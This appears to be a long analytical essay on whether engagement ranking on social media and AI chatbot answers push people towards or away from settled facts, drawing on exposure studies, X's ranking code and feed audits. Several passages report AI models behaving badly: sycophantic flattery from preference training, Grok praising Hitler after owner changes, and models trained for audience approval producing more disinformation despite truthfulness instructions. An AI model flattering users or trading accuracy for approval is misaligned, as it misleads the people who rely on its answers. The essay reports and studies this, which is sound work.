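Engagement figures can make false content look more widespread than it is, because people share only a small and unusual part of what they read. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that what people see is the better measure. They reviewed the research and found that a small minority of people accounts for most exposure to false and extreme material.

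| Content | Who saw or read it | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Extremist channels on YouTube, July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016 to 2019 | Less than 1% of Americans | 85% |

Many of these people went looking for the material. Viewers of extremist YouTube channels often subscribed to them or followed links from fringe sites, and only 0.4% of the platform's recommendations led to such channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites. David Rothschild, one of the review's authors, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it was "very, very rare" for people who came to YouTube for baking videos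 to end up at Nazi websites.

Most of the figures date from 2016 to 2021 and describe the United States or Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect higher exposure elsewhere, because platforms moderate less in other regions and languages. Many of the studies also classify whole websites and miss what people see inside mobile apps. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate among researchers over the evidence, in which one commentary in *Nature* called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

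Less than 1% of Americans consumed most of the vaccine-sceptical content, but in the survey Williams cites, 20% thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases. The two numbers come from different years and measure different things, but the gap is too large for heavy reading of anti-vaccine pages to account for most of the doubt. Some of it may come from politicians and television, which Budak and colleagues regard as major sources of false claims. A little sceptical content might also be enough to make some people doubt vaccines, or they might be drawing the wrong conclusion from material that no fact-checker would call false. The concentration of exposure is good evidence against blaming feeds full of falsehoods, but feeds could still keep people unsure in other ways.

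### Magnifying a demand that already exists

An algorithm may give people much more of something they already wanted. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes systems that both respond to people's behaviour and influence it, in ways nobody can yet reliably predict. For example, if a user lingers on a post that casts doubt on vaccines, the system shows more like it, and the user's later clicks partly reflect that selection. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such loops make it hard to separate audience demand from the effects of algorithms.

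Farrell and Shalizi's own model allows for this. They argue that search engines raised ρ by matching people to congenial groups more efficiently. A recommendation system that matched people more efficiently still would raise it again. If ρ went from 2/3 to 0.9, the share of people in groups of 100 or more would go from 13% to 63%, with the same people and the same dissatisfaction.

One of Williams's arguments is weaker for the same reason. He argues that if platforms did so much damage, America's problems with false belief would not be concentrated on the political right, since liberals and conservatives get the same algorithms. But the same algorithm can have very different effects on two audiences that want different things, just as a chain of shops that restocks whatever sells will end up with different stock in different towns.

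It is less clear how much magnifying happens in practice. If a 7% advantage in engagement became a 7% advantage in audience at each of ten rounds of sharing, a post's reach would nearly double. But on X, the only platform where Mosleh and colleagues could count views, low quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement, so most of the extra engagement did not turn into extra reach. Either X's system limits the spread of these posts, or the people who reshare them have few followers.

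### What would count against this position

The sceptics would be wrong about ranking if changing only the order of posts changed people's beliefs. An experiment to test this would have to keep the users and the pool of available posts the same, randomly assign people to different orderings, and ask them before and after how likely they think it is that, for example, vaccines cause autism. It should also ask what they think experts and other users believe, because Farrell expects a larger effect there. The usual experiment, which switches people to a chronological feed, doesn't keep the pool of posts the same.

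Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, discusses an experiment that used a browser extension to rerank people's X feeds. The experiment provided evidence that a platform's design can drive hostility toward political opponents, but it leaves open whether ranking changes factual beliefs.

If reranking people's feeds in an experiment didn't change their beliefs, that would support the sceptics only if the new ranking changed much of what people saw and lasted long enough to matter. Even then, the experiment couldn't detect any effect that ranking has by changing what people post, because everyone outside the few thousand participants would keep writing for the old algorithm.

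## The case that AI answers pull people towards expert opinion

In early 2026, three writers argued that chatbots give almost everyone the same answer, and that this answer is close to expert opinion. Someone who wants reasons to distrust vaccines can use a search engine to find a page that supplies them, but a chatbot writes its own answer. If the writers are right, AI answers will reduce disagreement on settled questions, whatever effect feeds have.

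### The argument

The journalist Dylan Matthews starts *Pro-social media* with an argument on X about Renee Good, whom a federal immigration agent shot and killed in her car in Minneapolis in January. Users disagreed over whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and some asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok told one user that she hadn't, and another that the agent wasn't justified in using lethal force. Many conservatives in the thread disliked these answers. Matthews says the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond in much the same way.

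Matthews calls a medium diverging if it drives people's pictures of reality apart, and converging if it brings them together. The printing press was diverging, partly because scholars could compare texts side by side and see the contradictions. American network television was converging, since 90% of the sets in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s showed one of three similar newscasts. Matthews thinks social media is diverging because its algorithms show each user a different selection of content. He expects chatbots to be converging, because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context, and he suspects that most people just ask a question without giving any.

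The philosopher Dan Williams, who thinks critics blame feeds for too much, argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026) that language models move influence back towards experts. Chris Roper quotes the central claim, that they are "a technocratising force", in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Williams compares the models to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens. According to the news site Hvylya, he also calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of the models.

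### Why the answers might follow the experts

The training data is part of the explanation. The largest sources of training text for Google's T5 and Meta's Llama models include Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and the PLOS scientific journals, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* Newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of this text than of the internet. A model that learns to continue such writing will often answer a factual question the way a reference work would.

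Companies then train the model further, partly on people's judgements of its answers. The Argument describes this stage as coaching models to match mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. This step is probably the weakest in the explanation, because people can rate an answer highly for being pleasant as well as for being right.

Williams also argues that a company hoping to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone has a financial reason to avoid partisan or false answers, which could damage its reputation or lead to lawsuits. Businesses that use a model for legal or medical work need it to be reliable, and the public may benefit from that reliability if the same model answers their questions.

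Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and they use similar data and hire from the same small pool of researchers. The models' answers also reach a huge audience. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

A chatbot's manner may also make people more receptive to expert opinion. Williams argues that experts who try to educate the public often seem condescending, whereas a chatbot is polite and can address a person's particular doubts. Readers may also leave sooner when they see an AI summary, while a feed funded by attention depends on keeping them. The Argument cites a Pew Research Center study in which users ended their browsing session after 26% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 16% of those that didn't. The study doesn't show that the people who left had the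 right answer, though.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he used tens of thousands of responses about policy and social beliefs from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. He found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok drew conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

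No real people took part in these conversations. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticized the column in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch used language models to play the users and gave half of them beliefs drawn from the survey. The simulated users discussed political subjects with each chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then calculated where each user ended up:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

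If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, this formula guarantees convergence. Two users who start 100 points apart finish 80 points apart, whatever that answer is. If the chatbot flatters them by shifting its answer halfway towards each user's view, they still converge, but only to 90 points apart. To drive them further apart, it would have to give answers more extreme than their own views. The calculation therefore can't show that chatbots change minds, but Burn-Murdoch did learn what the chatbots say and how much they adjust it to the user.

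Whether convergence also improves accuracy depends on the chatbot's answer. In the divided group described earlier, half the people give a true claim a 95% probability and half give it 5%. The table shows what happens if everyone in that group moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's answer.

| Chatbot's answer | Average belief afterwards | Spread (standard deviation) | Average Brier score |
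|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting beliefs) | 50% | 45 points | 0.45 |
| 98%, nearly right | 60% | 36 points | 0.29 |
| 50%, false balance | 50% | 36 points | 0.38 |
| 2%, badly wrong | 40% | 36 points | 0.48 |

All three answers reduce disagreement by the same amount, but only the first moves the average belief towards the truth.

Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* that instructed chatbots to persuade people, so ordinary answers may well move people less. A language model playing a user may also agree with a chatbot when a real person would not.

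*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, disputes the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, its author concluded that the survey data accentuated differences between the parties, and that the "far left" end was roughly where Barack Obama stood. The post also distinguishes moderate views from expert-aligned ones. On climate change, for example, broadcasters who gave sceptics equal time for the sake of balance helped to obscure what scientists agreed on.

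Burn-Murdoch found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe that vaccines are linked to autism or that elections were rigged, while chatbots almost never express agreement with such claims. This is his most relevant finding for settled questions, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

### Flattery and loaded questions

Clay Shirky, who studies technology at New York University, doubts that human feedback rewards accuracy. In *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, a 2025 panel discussion published by The UnPopulist, he argued that companies tuned their models by asking people which of two answers they liked better. People tend to like answers that confirm their views, so the result was flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. When OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, users protested so strongly that the company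 promised within 72 hours to bring back the old one. Shirky also expects chatbots built for groups to hide disagreements between members to keep everyone happy.

Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest doubt. He thinks it mainly affects a minority of users who have given the model a lot of context, and that the prospect of large legal payouts is pushing companies to reduce it, but he isn't sure of either. Burn-Murdoch reports that his chatbots still moved hardliners towards the centre when they had information about the user's politics. This is some evidence against severe flattery, but the users were simulated, and the result is only weak evidence about the effects of months of conversation with the same person.

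Even a model that doesn't flatter users can fail to correct them. If a user asks for the strongest case that vaccines cause autism, a chatbot may supply it. The Argument considers this problem and replies that a few companies still control production, even if what they produce varies. That reply works for an argument about who holds power, but readers' beliefs depend on the answers they get. The dissatisfied searchers Farrell and Shalizi describe would be likely to ask such questions. A chatbot might still serve them better than a search engine if it adds that the evidence points the other way.

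### Who controls the answer, and what if it is wrong?

Roper worries that society has replaced media owners with AI owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. The best-known test of how easily an owner can change a model's answers is Musk's work on Grok. The Argument recounts that in 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media are biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to undo many of the changes. One later analysis still placed Grok to the left of centre, while another found that it had moved right on government and the economy.

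These results suggest that an owner can shift a model somewhat but will struggle to overturn what it learned from its training data. DeepSeek supports the same conclusion, since it has a Chinese owner but produced nudges on American politics similar to those of its American competitors. *From Arse to Elbow* interprets Burn-Murdoch's results differently and argues that each chatbot leans the way its owner does. On settled questions, the failure with Grok is only partly reassuring, because it was crude enough to be widely noticed. A company that quietly softened its model's answers on a single subject might attract much less attention.

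Even a well-meaning company could spread mistakes. Matthews gives the example of CBS, which in 1961 fired the television reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Network viewers shared a slanted picture of the world. Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that a loss of diverse opinion could be dangerous.

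The usual reply is that a chatbot's errors lean towards mainstream rather than fringe opinion. This reply is strongest on settled questions, where mainstream expert opinion is very probably right. The greater danger on those questions is that a model misreports the experts, as Google's summaries sometimes misreport their sources. A mistake in a widely used model could give millions of people the same wrong answer, whereas a false post reaches only some users.

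### Would readers change their minds?

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. Most people will keep reading little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. This objection is awkward for Williams because he relies on similar evidence to argue that critics exaggerate the effects of feeds. If feeds that people scroll through every day barely change their beliefs, an occasional chatbot answer might not change them much either.

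Williams could reply that the two situations differ because a person who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer, at least sometimes, and the chatbot can respond to that person's own reason for doubt. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) notes that language models have persuaded some users to give up conspiracy beliefs. Experiments on this kind of persuasion test the argument more directly than anything in the three essays.

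### When training rewards approval

The commercial argument assumes that companies profit from accurate answers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what can happen when training rewards an audience's approval instead. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

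For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. The first training method taught the model to write more like the version most of them preferred. The second also taught it to predict their comments. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou then tested the models on new items. The simulated audience compared each trained model's messages with those of the original model, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods. In the social media task, the audience preferred Qwen's posts in 57.5% of comparisons after the second kind of training, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 188.6% increase, or about three more such posts in every hundred. One of Qwen's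 posts put the death toll of a bombing at 80, although the article said at least 78.

The other results are less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. The table shows how the share of social media posts containing disinformation changed, relative to the untrained model.

| Model and training | Audience with life stories | Audience with demographic profiles |
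|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, preferred posts and comments | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, preferred posts | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, preferred posts and comments | −29% | −3% |

Llama became more popular with both audiences while spreading less disinformation, so gaining approval doesn't always mean becoming less truthful. The increases in misleading sales claims and populist campaign rhetoric were more consistent, appearing on average with both audiences.

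Real people judged only some of the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the improvement in the simulation. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented facts, which might reduce the problem. Their models were also trying to persuade an audience rather than answer questions. The experiment supports Shirky's point that people can approve of something inaccurate, but it can't show how often this happens with chatbots.

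### How far advertising had spread by late 2026

ChatGPT carried its first advertisements in February 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans don't see the ads. OpenAI also began to allow some health and finance advertising in August, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

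Google has moved in the same direction with AI Mode, its conversational search. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google extended AI Mode ads in October to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* that a single AI Mode answer contained four paid placements in November.

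OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that interprets the conversation and selects the ads. This separation should stop an advertiser from changing a particular answer, but OpenAI still has an interest in longer conversations, especially if every follow-up question is another opportunity to show an ad. That gives the company behind an answer engine the same motive as the platform in Hébert and Zhong's model, although this isn't evidence that either company has trained its models to delay answers.

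The motive may also be weaker for chatbots than for feeds. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions and business customers as well as advertising, and it presents ChatGPT to advertisers as a place where people decide what to buy. Advertisers have little to sell to someone asking whether humans are warming the planet. A chatbot that evaded the question might also lose the user to a competitor that answered plainly.

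### Where the three positions part

The three positions disagree on four points, which evidence can test separately.

| Disputed point | Platforms gain from unresolved questions | Feeds reflect existing divisions | AI answers bring people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does ranking promote? | Whatever holds attention, possibly including posts that delay an answer | Mostly what users already want | Different and often divisive material for different users |
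| Does that change minds? | Yes, by keeping people unsure while they watch | Rarely, though it may distort their view of what others think | Yes, according to Matthews, by pulling their pictures of reality apart |
| Does the change concern settled facts? | It can, if people leave before they learn the answer | Probably not much, since many of the disputes are about values | Yes, including beliefs about vaccines |
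| Do AI answers open or close such questions? | They close them if users pay for answers, but may not if advertisers pay for attention | They close them for people who want to know, and give others the arguments they ask for | They close them for most people |

A reader can accept some points in a column and reject others. Williams, for example, is sceptical about the harm done by feeds and optimistic about AI answers. The last point is also largely independent of the others, because a chatbot could bring people closer to expert opinion even if feeds had never driven them away from it.

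## What engagement ranking promotes

Whether ranking changes beliefs depends partly on which posts it promotes, and the three positions disagree about that. Much of the evidence comes from X, where outside researchers compared the ranked feed with an unranked one. They found that the ranking favoured angry and partisan posts, including political posts that users said they would rather not see. They didn't check whether the posts were true.

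### How much a reply counts

Twitter (now X) published its ranking code in March 2023. The code left out the weights, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in an accompanying text file, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. In the list printed by Social Media Today, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If the tweet's author engaged with the reply, the weight was 75. Reporting a tweet had a weight of roughly −369, according to the newsletter helloai.

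X has since rebuilt the system. It released new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release code again every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). With the May release, X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, but it still sets the weights itself. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the updated code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link to the post and −234 for a report. It also finds about sixty predicted actions, while X's documentation lists fifteen.

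According to comments in the code, rare actions have large weights partly because their tiny predicted probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score. If replies are a tenth as common as likes, weighting them ten times as heavily makes the two contribute equally on average. A post gains from the reply weight when it draws unusually many replies relative to its likes.

Suppose that for every 10,000 users with similar tastes, a plain explainer about vaccines would get 100 likes and 5 replies, while an angry post on the same subject would get 20 likes and 50 replies. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the explainer scores 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.0005 × 13.5, or about 0.012. The angry post scores 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.069.

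| Weights | Explainer | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| August 2026 | 0.0075 | 0.026 |
| August 2026, explainer by a friend, angry post by a stranger | 0.015 | 0.0195 |

The last row includes two adjustments from the 2026 code. X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post if its author and the user follow each other, and it multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. The angry post still ranks first. It would drop from first place if the predicted rate were one report per 10,000 users, because that would take 0.0234 off its score of 0.026. The formula most favors posts that people argue with but don't report.

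People also reply to congratulate a friend or answer a question, so the weights alone don't show which posts benefit. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued after the 2023 release that the data a recommendation model learns from affect its behaviour much more than its code does. Researchers therefore have to look at real feeds to find out what the ranking promotes.

### Angry posts that users didn't want

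*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about each side.

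The table shows how far the ranked feed's average differed from the chronological feed's, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or own side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards opponents | – | −0.17 |
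| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological feed. The other differences are smaller. GPT-4 gave similar results when it rated the text of the tweets, so the pattern isn't only due to people seeing anger in whatever their opponents write.

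The bottom row counts against the view that feeds mostly supply what users want. Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own tests found that users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and a sceptic could argue that behaviour shows what people want better than a survey does. But time spent arguing with an infuriating tweet is weak evidence that someone wanted more like it.

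Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked feed. Partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets by the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want would therefore make a feed calmer but might also show them less disagreement. The result could differ with a larger selection, since the team chose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. When the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets by avoiding hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and tweets from the user's own side did not increase.

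The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The two feeds also drew on different sources, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the order of the posts.

### Posts that provoke replies

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that could explain this mismatch. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. The team scored the posts for the same values.

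The accounts that people followed generally posted material that fitted their values, but the posts that X's ranking was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Replies may explain this. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), most participants liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common actions. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, senior author Michael Bernstein complains that platforms treat angry engagement as a sign that users want more of the same.

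The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike. Because the study was observational, the main result could also have another explanation. A post that is popular across X might reach many users whose values it clashes with, regardless of what they reply to.

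*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, suggests that engagement has little to do with values. It compared engagement-ranked feeds with feeds reordered according to values. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.06, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This means they put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

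X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait. He said this was no longer true because in July 2026 the company had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change in the code that JOPR describes is smaller. It adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, which quadruples the weight, and applies only when the author and the user follow each other. Strangers' posts are still ranked against each other as before. The data Epstein and colleagues used predate the change by almost two years, so they can't show whether ragebait fell as much as Bier said.

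### Hostility and doubt

Neither audit measured accuracy, and a feed could become angrier without becoming less accurate. If a doctor attacks a politician for claiming that vaccines cause autism, readers might well rate the post as angry, partisan and hostile, although it gives the settled answer. A calm post can also leave a false impression.

Epstein and colleagues found that people see more of what they argue with, which may affect different users in opposite ways. Someone who accepts the evidence on vaccines and argues with people who reject it will see more posts rejecting it, and may start to think the question is still open. Someone who rejects the evidence and argues with doctors will see more posts by doctors.

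Research on whether false posts draw more engagement is also mixed. In *The clickbait paradox* (2026), Vijaykumar showed mock posts to 203 adults, who said they would be less likely to like or comment on false ones but no less likely to share them. Mosleh and colleagues instead counted actual likes and reshares, and found that low-rated news sites had a slight advantage.

To test whether ranking promotes doubt about settled facts, researchers could collect posts about vaccines and autism, sort them by whether they state the settled answer, deny it or present the question as open, and compare how often each kind appears in ranked and chronological feeds. They could also check whether posts that answer a question rank below posts that merely raise it, as Hébert and Zhong's model would predict for a platform that gains from delay. Milli, Epstein and their colleagues did neither. Their audits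 are good evidence that the ranking on Twitter and then X promoted hostile and disputed content in 2023 and 2024, but the narrower claim that it systematically promoted doubt about settled facts remains untested.

### How likes and shares can favour the extremes

A platform can promote extreme posts even if it isn't designed to favor them. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models how this can happen when the people with the strongest views are also the most active. The model concerns a fact with a true value on a scale, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's initial impressions and the platform's news items are both scattered around the true value in bell curves. Before clicking, a person can see only which side of a midpoint an item is on. Most people prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

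After clicking, a person sees exactly what the item claims and may like or share it. They do this only if the item is within half a standard deviation of their own view and they are an active user. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of being active is

1 − exp(−z² / 2)

where z is the distance between the person's view and the midpoint in standard deviations. The chance is 12% for someone half a standard deviation away, 39% at one and 86% at two.

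The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η, the weight that the platform chooses. In the long run, the clicks on items at position y on the scale are roughly proportional to

[1 + η × μ(y)] × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such items are, and μ(y) is the expected number of likes and shares per click. If η is 0, clicks follow the supply of items, which is greatest at the truth. If η is large, likes and shares mostly determine where clicks go. Suppose 5% of clicks on moderate items lead to a like or share, compared with 30% of clicks on extreme items. When η is 100, each click adds an average of 6 to a moderate item's popularity and 31 to an extreme item's. The extreme items therefore move up the list, where moderate users click on them too.

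Germano and colleagues simulated this process and measured misinformation and polarization. They define misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarization as the gap between what the two sides click on. Their polarization measure therefore describes what people read, not what they end up believing.

| | No weight on likes and shares | Weight of 100, extreme users more active | Weight of 100, everyone equally active |
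|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Polarization | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The last column shows how much the effect on accuracy depends on who is active. If everyone is equally likely to share, most shares come from the many people whose views are close to the truth, so rewarding shares makes the feed more accurate. A high weight raises engagement in both cases, so the platform has a reason to choose one. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high weight less profitable.

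The model fits settled questions less well than its vaccine example suggests, because its main results assume that the truth lies near the midpoint between the two sides. The true answer to whether vaccines cause autism is not halfway between yes and no. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth is far from the midpoint. On such a question, a ranking that favoured both ends of the scale would promote firm statements of the truth and firm denials over lukewarm posts. This would tend to produce disagreement more than uncertainty, although a reader who saw both ends might still be unsure.

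D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested the mechanism on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants saw lists of ten news articles about a single event, each labelled left, centre or right. They clicked on one, read it, and reported whether they would like or share it on social media. The topics were vaccination, climate change, immigration and gender policies.

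In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order, which let the team check the model's assumptions. Each step up the list made people about 9% more likely to click on an article, so they were roughly twice as likely to click on the top article as the tenth. People preferred articles that matched their own politics. About half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

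In the second experiment, the choices of 1,534 people changed the order that later participants saw. Some lists ranked articles only by clicks and were the same for everyone. Others gave likes and shares a weight of 100 and kept separate rankings for the left, the centre and the right. With the separate rankings, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. People in the centre showed no significant change. For right-wing participants, the average position of the most right-wing articles moved up from 7.7 to 3.2.

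Vaccination showed the largest shift towards extreme articles, while the shift on climate change was too small to be statistically significant. These results are the closest any of these studies comes to testing a settled question, but the labels describe the news outlet's politics, not the article's accuracy. The experiment also changed both the weight on likes and shares and whether the two sides had separate rankings. In the team's simulations, separate rankings did more to drive the sides apart, so changing the weight alone might have had a smaller effect. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three independent lists, which is few for a process in which early clicks influence later ones.

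### What authors learn to post

An audit compares feeds that draw on posts people have already written. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also affects what people write next. Authors notice which of their posts spread and write more like them, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Experiments that change the feed for only some readers can't detect this change in supply.

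Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of posts would be hostile on a platform that had never ranked by engagement. Authors have adapted to the ranking, so 20% of posts are now hostile, and the ranked feed raises the share people see to 30%. An experiment that switches people to a chronological feed would find a difference of 10 percentage points, although the full effect of ranking is 20. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own audit. If authors had already learned to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed was angrier too, and the comparison understated the effect of ranking.

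The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Some authors do try to learn what the ranking rewards. The newsletter helloai explained X's May release on the day it came out, for readers "trying to be seen on the platform", and the *Engagement Weight Calculator* calculates a sample tweet's score from the 2023 weights. The political scientist Kevin Munger argued earlier that audience feedback to content producers is by far the largest effect of social media. He bases this on his own model of supply and demand, so it's better treated as a hypothesis than as a measurement.

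Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking offers some evidence from a whole platform, where people writing posts had time to adapt. Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who didn't. After the change, the first group became more likely to report extreme political positions and showed more affective polarization. The shift towards extreme positions may have taken time to appear, as we would expect if people had to adapt their posts first. But the surveys can't separate the effect of new posts from the effect of reordering old ones, and the groups may have diverged for other reasons, such as the general election Italy held two months after Facebook announced the change.

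Authors might also become more careful if they notice that X's weights penalize posts that people are likely to report or mute. When El and Zou trained language models to please a simulated audience, the models became less truthful in some tests and more truthful in others.

Clementson's argument explains how ranking could do serious harm even if experiments on readers find no effect, so such experiments can't refute it. Testing it requires following authors, for example by tracking the same accounts before and after a platform changes its ranking weights and comparing them with similar accounts on a platform that didn't. X's boost for friends' posts in July 2026 is a good opportunity to do this. If Bier is right that the boost sharply reduced the reach of ragebait, people who used to post ragebait should gradually post less of it.

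## Whether changing the feed changes what users think

Researchers have tested whether ranking changes users' minds by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and surveying them afterwards. Large changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had almost no effect on political attitudes. On X, one experiment shifted opinions about current politics and another shifted feelings towards the opposing party. Few of the surveys asked about anything resembling a settled question.

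### Meta's experiments in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of academics design experiments on consenting users around the 2020 US election. The company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and couldn't suppress the findings, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

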